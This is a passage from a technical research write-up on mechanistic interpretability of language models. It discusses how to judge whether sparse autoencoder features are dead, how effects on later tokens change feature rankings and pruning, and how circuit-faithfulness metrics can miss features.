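Nobody seems to have published Q for transcoder features or for models much larger than Gemma 2 2B, although the tools are available. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes transcoders, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses two openly available cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and several later ones. One of the two is for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features in each of its 26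 layers, so a researcher could compare its Q directly with the SAE results.

The depth pattern might look different for cross-layer transcoders. Features that didn't closely match a single neuron generally had more than 80% of their writing strength, measured by the length of their decoder vectors, in later layers. A feature that reads at layer 5 might therefore do most of its writing at layers 15 to 25, where fewer attention layers remain to carry its output to later tokens. Its effect on those tokens could then be closer to that of a deep SAE feature than to that of a layer-5 SAE feature.

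## When a feature should be called dead

If much of a feature's effect is on later tokens, a researcher who checks only the next prediction can mistake a working feature for a useless one. Researchers usually call useless features "dead", but they use the word for several different findings.

| Finding | How to test it | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The feature never fires | Count its activations on a large sample of text | It fires on rarer text, or its direction affects the output when added artificially |
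| It fires but has no own-position effect | Ablate it where it fires and measure the next prediction | It changes later predictions |
| It has no total effect on the tested text | Ablate it where it fires and measure the next prediction and all later ones | It matters in other text, or other features make up for its absence |
| It has no effect even when switched on | Add its decoder direction at tokens where it is inactive | It has an effect in contexts nobody tried |

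Ablating a feature that never fires has no effect on loss, because there is nothing to remove. Switching the feature on might still change the loss.

### How rarely a feature has to fire

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, count a feature as dead only if it never activates on any input. They trained SAEs with the same design on many kinds of model, and the share of dead features ranged from under 5% to over 95%. It was near zero for GPT-2 and 72% for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. They could train an SAE with no dead features for every language model they tried.

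Much of this variation comes from the average of the model's activations. Let μ be the average vector and r a feature's reading direction. Before the SAE sets negative values to zero, the feature's response to a vector x is

$$r \cdot x = r \cdot \mu + r \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The term r·μ is the same at every token. If it is negative enough, the sum never rises above zero and the feature never fires. Simon and colleagues derive that, in an untrained SAE tested on 100,000 tokens, a share Φ(−4.26/γ) of the features never fire. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and γ is the length of the average vector relative to how much the vectors vary. The share is about one in 100,000 when γ is 1, and 39% when γ is 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3. Many SAEs also allow only a fixed number of features to fire at once, which keeps more features from ever firing. Subtracting the average vector before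 training cut the initial share of dead features on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. When a feature never fires, the cause may therefore be only how the SAE was trained.

Many researchers also call a feature dead if it fires very rarely. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.01% of the time as an example threshold. It repeats a 2023 estimate that dead features can make up 10 to 50% of a poorly tuned SAE. More recent figures depend heavily on the threshold. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined 610 SAEs on about 122,000 tokens and found that almost every feature fired at least once. But when they counted features that fired on fewer than 0.1% of tokens as dead, the average share of dead features ranged from 19 to 50% across SAE families.

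Whether a feature appears dead also depends on the sample size. If a feature has a 1 in 100,000 chance of firing on each token, independently of the others, it has an 89% chance of never firing in a sample of 12,000 tokens, a 30% chance in 122,000 tokens, and almost no chance in 10 million. Real firings cluster. A feature for a rare topic may fire fifty times in one document and nowhere else, so small samples are even more likely to miss it. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore tracks each feature's largest activation over 10 to 50 million tokens, and warns that counts from a single training batch often mark rare features as dead.

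Even an accurate firing rate doesn't measure how much effect a feature has when it fires. A feature that fires only at the first token of each 1,024-token text is active on just under 0.1% of tokens, so it would count as dead under Zhang and Wang's looser threshold. But features that fire at the first token may have some of the largest effects in the model on loss at later positions.

### Ablating at the wrong token and measuring at the wrong token

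A test confined to one position can go wrong if the researcher ablates the feature at a token where it isn't active, or ablates it where it is active but measures a prediction it doesn't affect.

The earlier test, in which the model has to name the person who received the apple, used the wrong source position for most of the features it ablated. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi ranked features by their estimated effects at the three name tokens and the final token, but ablated the top 100 only at the final token, where 98 of them were never active. Ablating each feature where it was active fixed the problem for all 100.

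Measuring the prediction at the final token was reasonable, since the model has to produce the name there. The 98 features act on that prediction from earlier tokens, so any effect they have on it occurs at a later position. A researcher who used only the original test could have concluded that almost all of the most important features were dead.

The other mistake is measuring too few predictions, such as ablating the label "the last token was Aunt" at "Sally" and measuring only the prediction of the full stop. The label is active at "Sally", so moving the ablation would make this test worse. The researcher has to keep the ablation at "Sally" and measure its effect on more predictions.

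Recording the feature's activation at the ablated token is a quick way to distinguish the two mistakes. If the activation is zero, the ablation hasn't tested the feature. If it is positive and the next prediction barely changes, the feature has little effect on the prediction at that position but could still affect later ones.

Elimadi's second task still has part of the first problem. The model must complete a span of years with an end year later than the start year. Elimadi ablated features only at the final token, where 14 to 21 of the top 100 were inactive, depending on the model and the SAE. Elimadi reports these separately and leaves them out of the average effect. This is right, because their zero effects come from the choice of token. They probably act at the start year, which also counted towards their original scores.

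Ablating at the final token works well for features whose effect occurs at that token. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) ablated groups of features at the last token of prompts that teach a task by example. Accuracy fell 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, depending on the task and the SAE.

### A cutoff on the total effect

Few tests of whether a feature is alive count its effect on later predictions. Rofin and colleagues used one such test on Gemma 2 2B and removed the 1,819 features (11%) whose summed KL divergence averaged less than 0.05 nats.

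Rofin and colleagues ablated each feature at its peak, which gives it the best chance of passing the cutoff for dead features. But a feature could still fail if its effect comes after their ten-token window. The 1,819 features might also include some with no activating texts, which could not have passed.

They don't report how many features pass this cutoff but would fail the same cutoff applied only to the source position. Their method already produces the numbers needed to find out:

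1. For each feature, average the KL divergence at the source position over the same texts.
2. Average the sum over the source and later positions.
3. Count the features for which the first average is below 0.05 and the second is at least 0.05.

We can work out roughly where these features would be. If T is a feature's total KL divergence, its share at the source is about T/(1+Q), where Q is the delayed-to-immediate ratio. The later predictions rescue the feature if

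$$0.05 \le T < 0.05\,(1 + Q)$$

For a typical feature with Q = 0.33, this is a narrow range, from 0.05 to 0.067 nats. For a feature with Q = 10, it runs from 0.05 to 0.55 nats. So counting later positions should change whether only a few typical features are called dead, but it should change this for many features whose effect is mostly at later positions.

Some of these rescues would be trivial. A feature with an effect of 0.045 nats at the source position and 0.01 nats afterwards passes the 0.05-nat threshold only because the total includes later positions. Separately counting the features whose later effects reach 0.05 nats on their own would help.

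The 0.05-nat cutoff is also arbitrary, and a cutoff that suits one setup can be far too strict for another. In Elimadi's corrected test, the median KL divergence from ablating one of the top 100 features was only about 0.001 nats, and at least nine in ten were at or below about 0.02. With a cutoff of 0.05 on that one prediction, nearly all of these features would count as dead, even though Elimadi chose them for their importance to the task. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the two studies use different models and Elimadi didn't pick the texts for strong activations.

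### When other features make up for the loss

A feature can also fail a test of total effect because other parts of the model carry the same information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied a network with a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "of", from content words. Ablating that unit's output changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes the small change to redundancy, since training spreads the same information over many units, and recommends removing the shared direction from all of them at once.

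How well the model compensates for a deleted feature seems to depend on the SAE. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* deleted features that fire on only one vocabulary item. This lowered the model's score for that item in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. But with the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the item returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96 to 98% of the time. The paper calls these features locally redundant. They fire and carry information about the token, so a small ablation effect is poor evidence that they are useless.

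Ablating a group of related features together can reveal redundancy among them. If each feature alone has almost no total effect but the group has a large one, it would be a mistake to call them all dead, though removing one may still be fine.

### Features that do nothing when removed but can steer the output

Steering means switching a feature on artificially, usually by adding its decoder direction to the model's activation vector. It tests what effects the feature could have, whereas ablation tests what the feature was doing in the given text.

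A feature can look almost dead when ablated on the text where it usually fires, even though its direction has a strong effect elsewhere. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logit of a closing bracket and fires mostly in code where the bracket is already almost certain. If the bracket has a probability of 99.9%, ablating the feature lowers it to 99.3% and raises the loss by 0.006 nats. At a token where the bracket has a probability of 1%, switching the feature on raises this to 6.9%, which would lower the loss by 1.9 nats if a bracket came next.

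*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports a more extreme case in a toy model trained to reconstruct 32 inputs after compressing them into 8 dimensions. The model stored some pairs of inputs as opposite directions along the same line, which saves space. For one such pair, the SAE learned a single feature for the whole line. SAE activations can't be negative, so the feature always fired on one input and never on the other.

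Ablating the feature had exactly zero effect for that other input. But when Bal forced the feature's activation to a negative value, the model's output for that input rose 310 times as much as its other outputs moved on average. Bal found five cases like this in two SAEs, with ratios from 143 to 310.

This is clear evidence that a feature with zero ablation effect can still have a steering effect. It doesn't show that features often activate without having any effect, because in all five cases the feature was inactive on the input being tested. The same feature had a large ablation effect on the opposite input. The steering also used negative activations, which the SAE would never produce by itself. The toy model has no token positions, so the experiment didn't test effects at later positions.

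Zhang and Wang describe a similar case in the language model Pythia-160M. One feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", but their decoder directions are fairly similar. Zhang and Wang added each direction at tokens where neither feature was active, so ablating either one there would have done nothing. This raised the logit of one chosen token by an average of 0.56 for the first direction and 0.61 for the second. Control pairs with similar decoder lengths and firing counts but less similar directions had a clearly smaller effect.

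A feature that can steer the model but has no ablation effect is of little use for explaining what the model does on ordinary text, though it might still be useful for controlling the model. The last row of the table is therefore a much stronger claim than the others. It is also hard to establish, because almost any direction will change the output if the researcher adds enough of it. A fair test would use activations no larger than those the SAE normally produces, try many contexts, and measure later predictions as well as the next one.

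### When an idle feature looks alive

Counting later predictions makes a researcher less likely to call a working feature dead, but more likely to count a dead one as working. Subtracting any vector disturbs the model a little, and KL divergence is never negative, so these disturbances add up. Suppose removing an arbitrary vector causes a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats at each prediction. The total over eleven predictions would be 0.0011 nats, far below Rofin and colleagues' cutoff. Over 500 predictions it would be 0.05 nats, enough for every feature to count as working.

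Signed changes in loss can cancel, but their sum gets noisier as more positions are included. Suppose ablating an idle feature changes the loss at each position by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. If the changes are independent, their total over 1,000 predictions has a standard deviation of 0.32. Averaging over 100 texts reduces this to 0.032, compared with 0.001 for the effect at the feature's own position. The researcher would need 1,000 times as many texts to measure the total as precisely.

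The SAE's reconstruction error can also make a dead feature seem alive if the ablation removes the error along with the feature, as may have happened in Rofin and colleagues' test. The error can't have pushed every feature over the cutoff, since 1,819 failed, but it could have pushed some. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing each ablation with a run that includes the SAE with all its features intact, so the error is present in both.

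#### A matched random direction

To find out how much of a total is just disturbance, the researcher can repeat the measurement with a random direction of the same size:

1. At the token where the feature fires, record the length of the vector that the ablation subtracts.
2. At the same token, subtract a vector of that length in a random direction instead, and run the rest of the model.
3. Measure the effect at the same readout positions, and average over the same texts.
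4. Repeat with perhaps 100 random directions, and check how many have a larger effect than the feature.

Suppose a feature has a total KL divergence of 0.06 nats over 200 predictions, and the random directions range from 0.03 to 0.08. The feature passes a cutoff of 0.05, but its effect is no larger than a random direction can produce. Another feature has a total of 0.03 and fails the cutoff, yet its effect is clearly real because none of its random directions exceeds 0.01. Comparing own-position and later-position effects with their controls separately would also show whether the feature exceeds its controls at its own position, at later positions, or both.

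A random direction drawn evenly from the whole space may be too weak a control, because models probably respond less to directions that their activations rarely use. The decoder directions of other features, rescaled to the right length, would make a stricter control.

Ablating randomly chosen features is a common alternative, but it can repeat the mistake of ablating at the wrong token. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), ablating 16 selected features changed the model's behaviour on 12.1% of test statements, compared with 0.7% for random features. Most of the SAE's 16,384 features are presumably inactive at any given token, and ablating an inactive feature has no effect. If the random features were mostly inactive, that partly explains their low score. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* uses fairer controls, which fire about as often and as strongly as the selected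 features. These controls could still be inactive at the ablated token, whereas a random direction of fixed length always changes something.

When thousands of features are tested, some will beat the control by luck. If all 16,384 features in an SAE were idle and each had a 5% chance of passing, about 819 would look alive. A second test on new texts would remove most of them.

A feature that fails to beat its control isn't necessarily dead, because the measurement may be too noisy to tell. Suppose its average signed total is 0.002 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.044. If an effect of 0.02 nats would matter for the researcher's purpose, this interval is too wide to rule one out. If the interval ran from −0.005 to 0.009, the researcher could reasonably say that the feature's signed total effect on that kind of text is too small to matter. They would still need an unsigned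 measure to rule out large effects that cancel.

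## How counting later positions changes rankings and pruning

Researchers rank features to decide which ones to study first, and they prune by removing the features at the bottom of the ranking. Counting later positions changes a ranking only if the share of the effect that arrives later differs between features. For a single ablation measured in KL divergence, this follows from the definition of Q, the later-position effect divided by the own-position effect:

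$$\text{total} = \text{own} + \text{later} = \text{own} \times (1 + Q)$$

If every feature had a Q of 3, every total would be four times the own-position effect, and the ranking would stay the same. A feature with half the own-position effect of another ranks above it only if its 1 + Q is more than twice the other's.

### How far the order can move

In the Gemma 2 2B layer that Rofin and colleagues studied, the natural logarithm of Q had a standard deviation of 1.23 among features unrelated to code, maths or text structure. If the median Q were 1, a feature one standard deviation above it on the log scale would have a Q of 3.42, and a feature one below would have a Q of 0.29. If both had an own-position effect of 0.10 nats, their totals would be 0.44 and 0.13 nats, a factor of 3.4 apart. The median is probably nearer to 0.33, which would reduce the factor to 1.9, because a Q well below 1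 adds little to the total.

The largest own-position effects exceed typical ones by far more than a factor of two or three. Noël measured 300 features in each of nine SAEs that Google released. The top 5% of features accounted for 36 to 73% of the summed effect, depending on the SAE, and the largest effect was 33 to 464 times the median. A factor of 3.4 therefore can't lift a typical feature to the top of the ranking, and it mostly reorders features whose effects were already close.

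If own-position effects follow a log-normal distribution, those shares imply that the logarithm of the effect has a standard deviation between about 1.3 and 2.3. If Q is also unrelated to the size of the own-position effect and has a median of 0.33, roughly 80 to 90% of the features in the top tenth by own-position effect would also be in the top tenth by total effect. With a median Q of 1, that share would fall to between two thirds and four fifths. A window longer than ten tokens would raise Q, so more features would change rank.

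The identity holds for KL divergence because both parts are positive. Signed changes in loss can cancel, so a feature that helps at its own token but hurts at later ones can have a total near zero. Rankings can therefore change much more than they do with KL divergence.

It also fails for averages. Rofin and colleagues computed Q for each text and then averaged, but if a bar marks an average over texts, the average total is

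$$\overline{\text{total}} = \overline{\text{own}} \times (1 + \overline{Q}) + \text{Cov}(\text{own}, Q)$$

The covariance is usually negative because Q is large when the effect at the source is small. In the earlier example, one text out of ten raised the average Q to about 1,000. With that average, the identity would give an average total of about 90 nats, but the true average is 0.145 nats. The ratio of the average effects, 0.61, does satisfy the identity. The spread of 1.23 describes averaged ratios, so the spread that determines rankings may well be different.

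### Choosing the source token

A feature's rank also depends on where in the text the researcher ablates it. Noël's six SAEs rarely placed a feature's strongest activation on the same token, even though each differed from the others in only one reasonable training choice, such as the learning rate or the order of the texts. Any two SAEs agreed on the token for 18.1% of features with 96 sequences but only 10.0% with 1,536, because more text contains more tokens where the strongest activation could fall. Google's released SAEs agreed more often, but even the best pair did so for only 48% of matched features.

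This makes rankings from different SAEs look less consistent than they are. Their disagreements about particular features nearly disappeared when Noël ablated at the same tokens in all six. The expected squared correlation between measurements from different SAEs rose from 0.74 to 0.87, but that follows arithmetically from the drop in disagreement, so it isn't separate evidence.

The result was less clear on a second model, Gemma 3 1B. Disagreement fell from 11.9% of the variance in measured effects to 2.4%, but only to 6.3% when Noël chose the shared tokens by a different rule. The test also covers only features that fire at common tokens in all six SAEs, which were about half of the features evaluated on the first model and a third on the second. These features probably depend less than most on the choice of token.

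The choice of token also matters within a single SAE. In an earlier version of the experiment, differences between firings of the same feature made up 67.4% of the variance, more than the differences between features and between SAEs combined. Noël found that the token's position in the text and the strength of the activation explained only 0.5% of these differences. A researcher therefore can't correct for a badly chosen token afterwards, and has to ablate the feature at several of its firings.

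Summing over readouts doesn't solve this. In the table of effects E(t,s), each firing of a feature has its own row, and a total adds up only one row. Suppose the label "the last token was Aunt" fires at "Sally" in two passages, but "Aunt" comes up again only in the first. Ablating the label might have a total effect of 0.46 nats in the first passage and 0.01 in the second, with an own-position effect of 0.01 in both. If the label fires slightly harder in the second passage, it ends up near the bottom of the ranking, even though the researcher counted every later prediction.

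A total can depend more on the choice of token than an own-position score does. Noël's sequences were 512 tokens long, and the tokens that two SAEs chose for the same feature were a median of 118 positions apart, so totals that run to the end of the text would typically cover 118 more predictions for one SAE than for the other. Noël found that own-position effects were only slightly larger at earlier tokens (a correlation of −0.09), but totals would favour early tokens much more. Counting the same number of later tokens after every firing removes this difference in length, but it doesn't help if the chosen passage never uses the feature again.

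Some pairs of SAEs will disagree even when they are compared on the same tokens. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* found that features for the same word on the same model can be necessary in one family of SAEs and redundant in another. A ranking therefore applies only to one SAE's features, and researchers should check it on a second family before treating it as a fact about the model.

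### Dividing by the size of the ablation

Some features write much longer vectors into the residual stream than others, so ablating them disturbs the model more. Noël found a median length of 3.60 for the rarest tenth of features and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth. One way to adjust for this is to divide each effect by the length of the removed vector.

This can reverse a conclusion. Noël compared the rarest tenth of features in a trained SAE with features that fired about as often in an untrained one. The trained features had 0.68 times the effect of the untrained ones when measured directly, but 1.69 times the effect after division. Both 95% confidence intervals exclude 1, although the groups contained only 40 and 35 features.

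Noël recommends reporting the divided effect. That suits measuring how sensitive the model is to a direction, but the undivided effect is better for pruning, because removing a feature removes everything it writes. Dividing by length also corrects only partly for size. The KL divergence from a small ablation grows roughly with the square of the removed vector's length, so if two features write in the same direction and one writes a vector four times as long, its effect is about sixteen times as large before division and about four times as large afterwards.

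The own-position and later-position effects come from the same ablation, so the researcher divides both by the same number, which leaves Q unchanged. This division can change which features rank highest, but it can't correct for leaving out later positions.

### What pruning a feature costs

Pruning a feature means setting its activation to zero wherever it fires. The total effect therefore depends on how often the feature fires and how much each firing matters. In this invented example, effects are in nats of KL divergence.

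| Feature | Own-position effect per firing | Q | Total per firing | Firings per 10,000 tokens | Own-position effect per 10,000 tokens | Total per 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.050 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| E | 0.020 | 4 | 0.100 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| F | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.006 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Suppose the researcher has to remove one of the three features. Using either score per firing, they would remove F, which adds the most loss because it fires so often. Using the own-position effect per 10,000 tokens, they would remove E, which adds 0.20 nats. Only the total per 10,000 tokens would lead them to remove D, which adds 0.11 nats. Ignoring how often features fire is a worse mistake here than ignoring later positions, and that may be common in real SAEs, where firing rates vary by several orders of magnitude.

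The example assumes that the increases in loss from removing individual features add up, which they often don't. A researcher can only measure the effect of removing many features by removing them together.

### Existing pruning experiments

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner and colleagues removed the virtual weights of Anthropic's one-layer model, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Ranking the weights by their raw size worked far worse. Performance was badly damaged when only 1% of the weights remained, which is about as many as the original model has parameters.

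These are connections rather than features, so the result doesn't show that 70% of features can be removed. A feature can lose most of its connections and still matter through the rest. Since this model's transcoder features have no effect at later positions, own-position and total scores would rank them identically. Connections that run through attention carry information from earlier tokens to later predictions, but the researchers didn't compare their score with one that excludes those predictions.

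Early rules for pruning features often ignored their effects on the model's predictions. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) removed SAE features with a short direction vector, a maximum activation below 1 or a firing rate below one in a million. Rules like these remove features that hardly ever fire, but they can't distinguish a useful feature from a useless one that fires just as often and as strongly.

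Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, pruned cross-layer transcoder features by their estimated effect on the answer. For each feature at each token, they took the difference in activation between a normal and an altered prompt and used gradients to estimate how much that difference changed the answer. They kept only the highest-scoring activations and measured how far the pruned model's last prediction was from the original's. On the task of naming who received the apple, 100 selected activations did as well as about 4,000 chosen at random from the active ones.

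Their method also beat keeping the strongest activations. With 200 activations kept on Gemma 2 2B, the KL divergence on the naming task was 0.52 for their method and 1.18 for the strongest activations. On a task about completing a function's documentation, the values were 0.30 and 0.43. This is good evidence that estimated effects are a better guide to pruning than activation strength.

Chen and colleagues didn't show whether total scores are better than own-position scores, because they used only the last prediction, both to score features and to test the pruned model. The effect on that prediction is the own-position effect for a feature at the last token, but only one of many later-position effects for a feature at an earlier token. They could therefore have removed a feature that every earlier prediction depended on without seeing any harm.

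Chen and colleagues' results also show why scores from single ablations may not be additive. When they replaced one feature at a time, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect on average, and beyond roughly the top 200 the ranking was no better than random. They attribute this to redundancy. Another possible reason is that they replaced each activation with its value on the altered prompt, which changes nothing if the two values are the same.

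Some features also mattered more in combination. A feature for tokens starting with "J" just missed the cutoff, but it strengthened the effect of a feature for given names. Taking such pairs into account reduced the number of activations needed for the same result from 75 to 50.

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) scored features by activation times the gradient of the next-token loss. They kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the summed scores as a core, retrained the rest of the SAE around it, and repeated this seven times on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The final core had 197 features, all selected in both of the last two rounds. When they started instead from a random core of the same size, the SAE almost stopped using it during training.

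If they backpropagated the loss over the whole text, as is usual, their scores include effects at later positions. But the scores don't separate these from effects at the feature's own position, so we can't tell whether the later effects changed which features they kept. They also score each feature by the 99th percentile of its values over the sampled tokens, so a feature that fires on fewer than 1% of those tokens gets a score of zero, however much it matters when it fires. Since they retrained the SAE after each selection, they didn't measure how much removing the other features raises the language model's loss.

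In a fourth study, *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) addressed a different question. They removed weights from language models and checked which SAE features still had a match afterwards. Rare features survived best. After they removed the smallest 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth.

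Borobia and colleagues then ablated the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched features one at a time. The average KL divergence at the final token differed by at most 1.2% between the groups, and they concluded that survival doesn't predict importance. This is weak evidence, because they seem to have replaced the model's vector with the SAE's reconstruction, which missed 36 to 41% of the variance in the unpruned models. The KL divergences in those models were between 0.5 and 0.9 nats, which is suspiciously large for removing one feature. Most of that is probably reconstruction error, which is the same for every feature and would hide any difference between the groups. They also didn't measure effects on predictions at earlier tokens.

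### A direct comparison of the two scores

No published study appears to have pruned the same SAE or transcoder once by own-position scores and once by total scores and compared the results. The experiment would be fairly simple:

1. Choose an SAE at a layer with many attention layers after it, such as layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.
2. Ablate each feature at a random sample of its firings, and record the KL divergence at the source and over the next 200 tokens.
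3. Average the own-position effects and the totals separately, and multiply both by the feature's firing rate.
4. Remove the lowest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of features under each score, setting them to zero wherever they fire and keeping the SAE's reconstruction error.
5. Measure the loss at every position in new texts.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with equal numbers of features chosen at random, and with those that fire least often.

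The firing-rate baseline is essential because both scores include the firing rate. If removing the rarest features does just as little damage, the ablations have added nothing. The random baseline can also mislead, because a random set may fire far more often than the set it is compared with. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* avoids this problem by using 20 matched random sets for each test. On one task, ablating nine chosen features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating the matched sets left it at 93.6% on average. The pruning test could include matched sets alongside purely random ones.

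Pruning by either score will probably remove mostly the same features, which would make the difference in loss small. If 5,000 features are pruned under each score and 4,500 of them are the same, the researcher can remove only the 500 unique to the own-position score and, separately, only the 500 unique to the total score, then compare the losses. If later effects matter for pruning, removing the first group should increase the loss more.

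Running the same test at layer 24 would be a check, because later effects are so small there that both scores should lead to nearly the same choice of features. If total scores did much better there too, their advantage would have to come from something other than later effects.

Total scores have a built-in advantage in this test because they include effects at the same kinds of position where the researcher measures the loss. They could still do worse, because the small disturbances that any ablation causes would add up over 200 readouts and could make the ranking of weak features unreliable. Later effects may also be more redundant than own-position effects, and removing thousands of features at once could also remove their backups, in which case even total scores would understate the damage.

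## What a circuit misses when later effects are left out

Pruning removes the features that matter least across ordinary text. Researchers looking for a circuit remove far more, keeping only the parts of the model that produce one behaviour, such as completing "Aunt" with "Sally". The positions they search and the predictions they measure affect whether those parts seem to be enough and whether any seem to be missing.

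### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour by itself. To test this, a researcher picks a metric m, often the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, and runs the model with everything outside the circuit C ablated. Marks and colleagues, who introduced circuits made of SAE features, define faithfulness as

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

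where M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than having no circuit at all. To ablate a feature, they set it to its average value at that position over the task's prompts. This keeps whatever the prompts have in common.

Other papers use different formulas for faithfulness. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) divides m(C) by m(M) without subtracting a baseline. It also reports "hard" faithfulness, how often the circuit and the full model have the same top prediction at the final token. Elimadi's *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* subtracts a baseline taken from a prompt with the two names swapped.

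These choices can change the score substantially. Suppose the right name beats the wrong one by 4 points in the full model, by 3 in the circuit, and by 1 when every part is set to its average value. Faithfulness is then 0.67 by Marks and colleagues' formula and 0.75 without a baseline. If the baseline is instead a swapped prompt, on which the model prefers the wrong name by 4 points, the same circuit scores 0.88. A circuit reported as 90% faithful in one paper may therefore score much lower by another paper's standard.

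A circuit is complete if it includes everything that contributes to the behaviour. Marks and colleagues test this by ablating the circuit and computing the faithfulness of the rest of the model, F(M∖C), which should be close to 0.

Scoring the rest of the model with the circuit ablated catches only some omissions. Suppose two features each carry the answer and either one is enough. A circuit with just one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but so does the rest of the model, which reveals the missing copy. Now suppose the model needs both the name feature at "Sally" and the label "the last token was Aunt", and the circuit contains only the name. Ablating the name destroys the behaviour, so the rest of the model scores 0 and the circuit looks complete even though it lacks the label.

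The faithfulness test would reveal the missing label only if the researcher ablates the label when running the circuit. If the label stays in the model as part of the background, the circuit scores 1 and the rest of the model scores 0, which are the ideal scores, even though the circuit is missing a step.

### Which effects a search counts

In the table of effects E(t,s), the diagonal contains the own-position effects, and the sum of each row is a total effect. To find a circuit for the answer at one position, s*, a researcher needs the column for s*, which contains the effects of every earlier token on that answer. The layout is the same if the researcher measures a logit difference instead of loss.

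| What the researcher does | Effects that decide what gets in | What the circuit can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Discards features with small own-position effects, then searches | The diagonal | Features that matter only at later tokens |
| Searches only at the token that produces the answer | The single cell E(s*,s*) | Everything computed at earlier tokens |
| Searches all tokens, but for one answer | The column for s* | The same features' effects on other predictions |

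Suppose the label "the last token was Aunt" has an effect of 0.01 nats at "Sally" and 0.45 nats at the second "Aunt". A cutoff of 0.05 on own-position effects removes this label before the search begins. The search can still find the name feature, but not the label that lets the model locate the name. None of the circuit methods described here filters features this way, but it could easily happen if a researcher started from a dictionary that someone had already pruned by own-position scores.

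Searching only at the final token is a more familiar mistake. In one of Marks and colleagues' prompts, "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to choose between "do" and "does". The right choice depends on "athlete", four tokens before the end. A search at "like" would find features that promote one verb form but miss the features that detected a singular subject. Elimadi's first ablation test covered only the final token, so it also missed the features at the names.

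An ordinary search that backpropagates from the final answer avoids both mistakes. One backward pass estimates the whole column. The search scores the label at "Sally" by its effect on the prediction at the second "Aunt". It doesn't use the prediction right after "Sally", so a small effect there can't lower the label's score.

This works only if attention patterns aren't frozen, and saturated attention can still hide the label.

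### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues treat every SAE feature at every token as a possible part of the circuit, along with the SAE's reconstruction error at each token. They score each part a by its indirect effect on the metric:

$$\text{IE} = m\left(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\right) - m\left(x_{\text{clean}}\right)$$

For example, the clean prompt might be "The teacher" and the patch prompt "The teachers", with m as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The "do" means that they run the clean prompt but set a to its value from the patch prompt. For text with no natural counterpart, they set a to zero instead. They estimate these effects with integrated gradients, keep the parts whose absolute effect exceeds a threshold, and then score the connections between parts in a similar way.

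The researchers treat positions differently depending on the data. When all prompts follow one template, they count the same feature at two positions as two separate parts of the circuit and average each one's effect over the prompts. In free text, the fifth token of one passage doesn't correspond to the fifth token of another, so they add up a feature's effects over all positions in each passage, then average over passages. The feature then appears in the circuit only once.

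Summing a feature's effects over token positions includes what earlier tokens contribute to the answer, but effects with opposite signs cancel. If a feature raises the metric by 0.50 at one token and lowers it by 0.45 at another, its combined score is 0.05. A threshold of 0.1 would exclude this feature from the circuit, although either effect alone would have been large enough to keep it.

On four kinds of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, feature circuits with fewer than 100 parts accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating a few parts of the feature circuits eliminated the performance, even with all the SAE errors left in place, whereas eliminating it through the neuron circuits required ablating hundreds of neurons.

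This is good evidence that the model has no independent backup for these tasks. It is weaker evidence that the circuits contain every step, because ablating a single indispensable step would give the same result. Marks and colleagues also start the faithfulness test at layer 2 of this six-layer model, because the earliest layers mostly respond to specific words, which differ between the prompts used to find the circuit and those used to test it. This is sensible, but a feature missing from the first layers wouldn't lower the score, and we expect many of the features with large effects on later tokens to be in those layers.

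The circuit examined by hand is far from complete. To keep it readable, the threshold was raised to 0.1, which left 86 parts and a faithfulness of 0.21. The circuit still includes a path across several tokens. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others that mark the boundary of the relative clause help move this information to the end of the clause, where the model picks the verb. A search at the final token alone would have found only the end of this path.

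### Keeping positions apart

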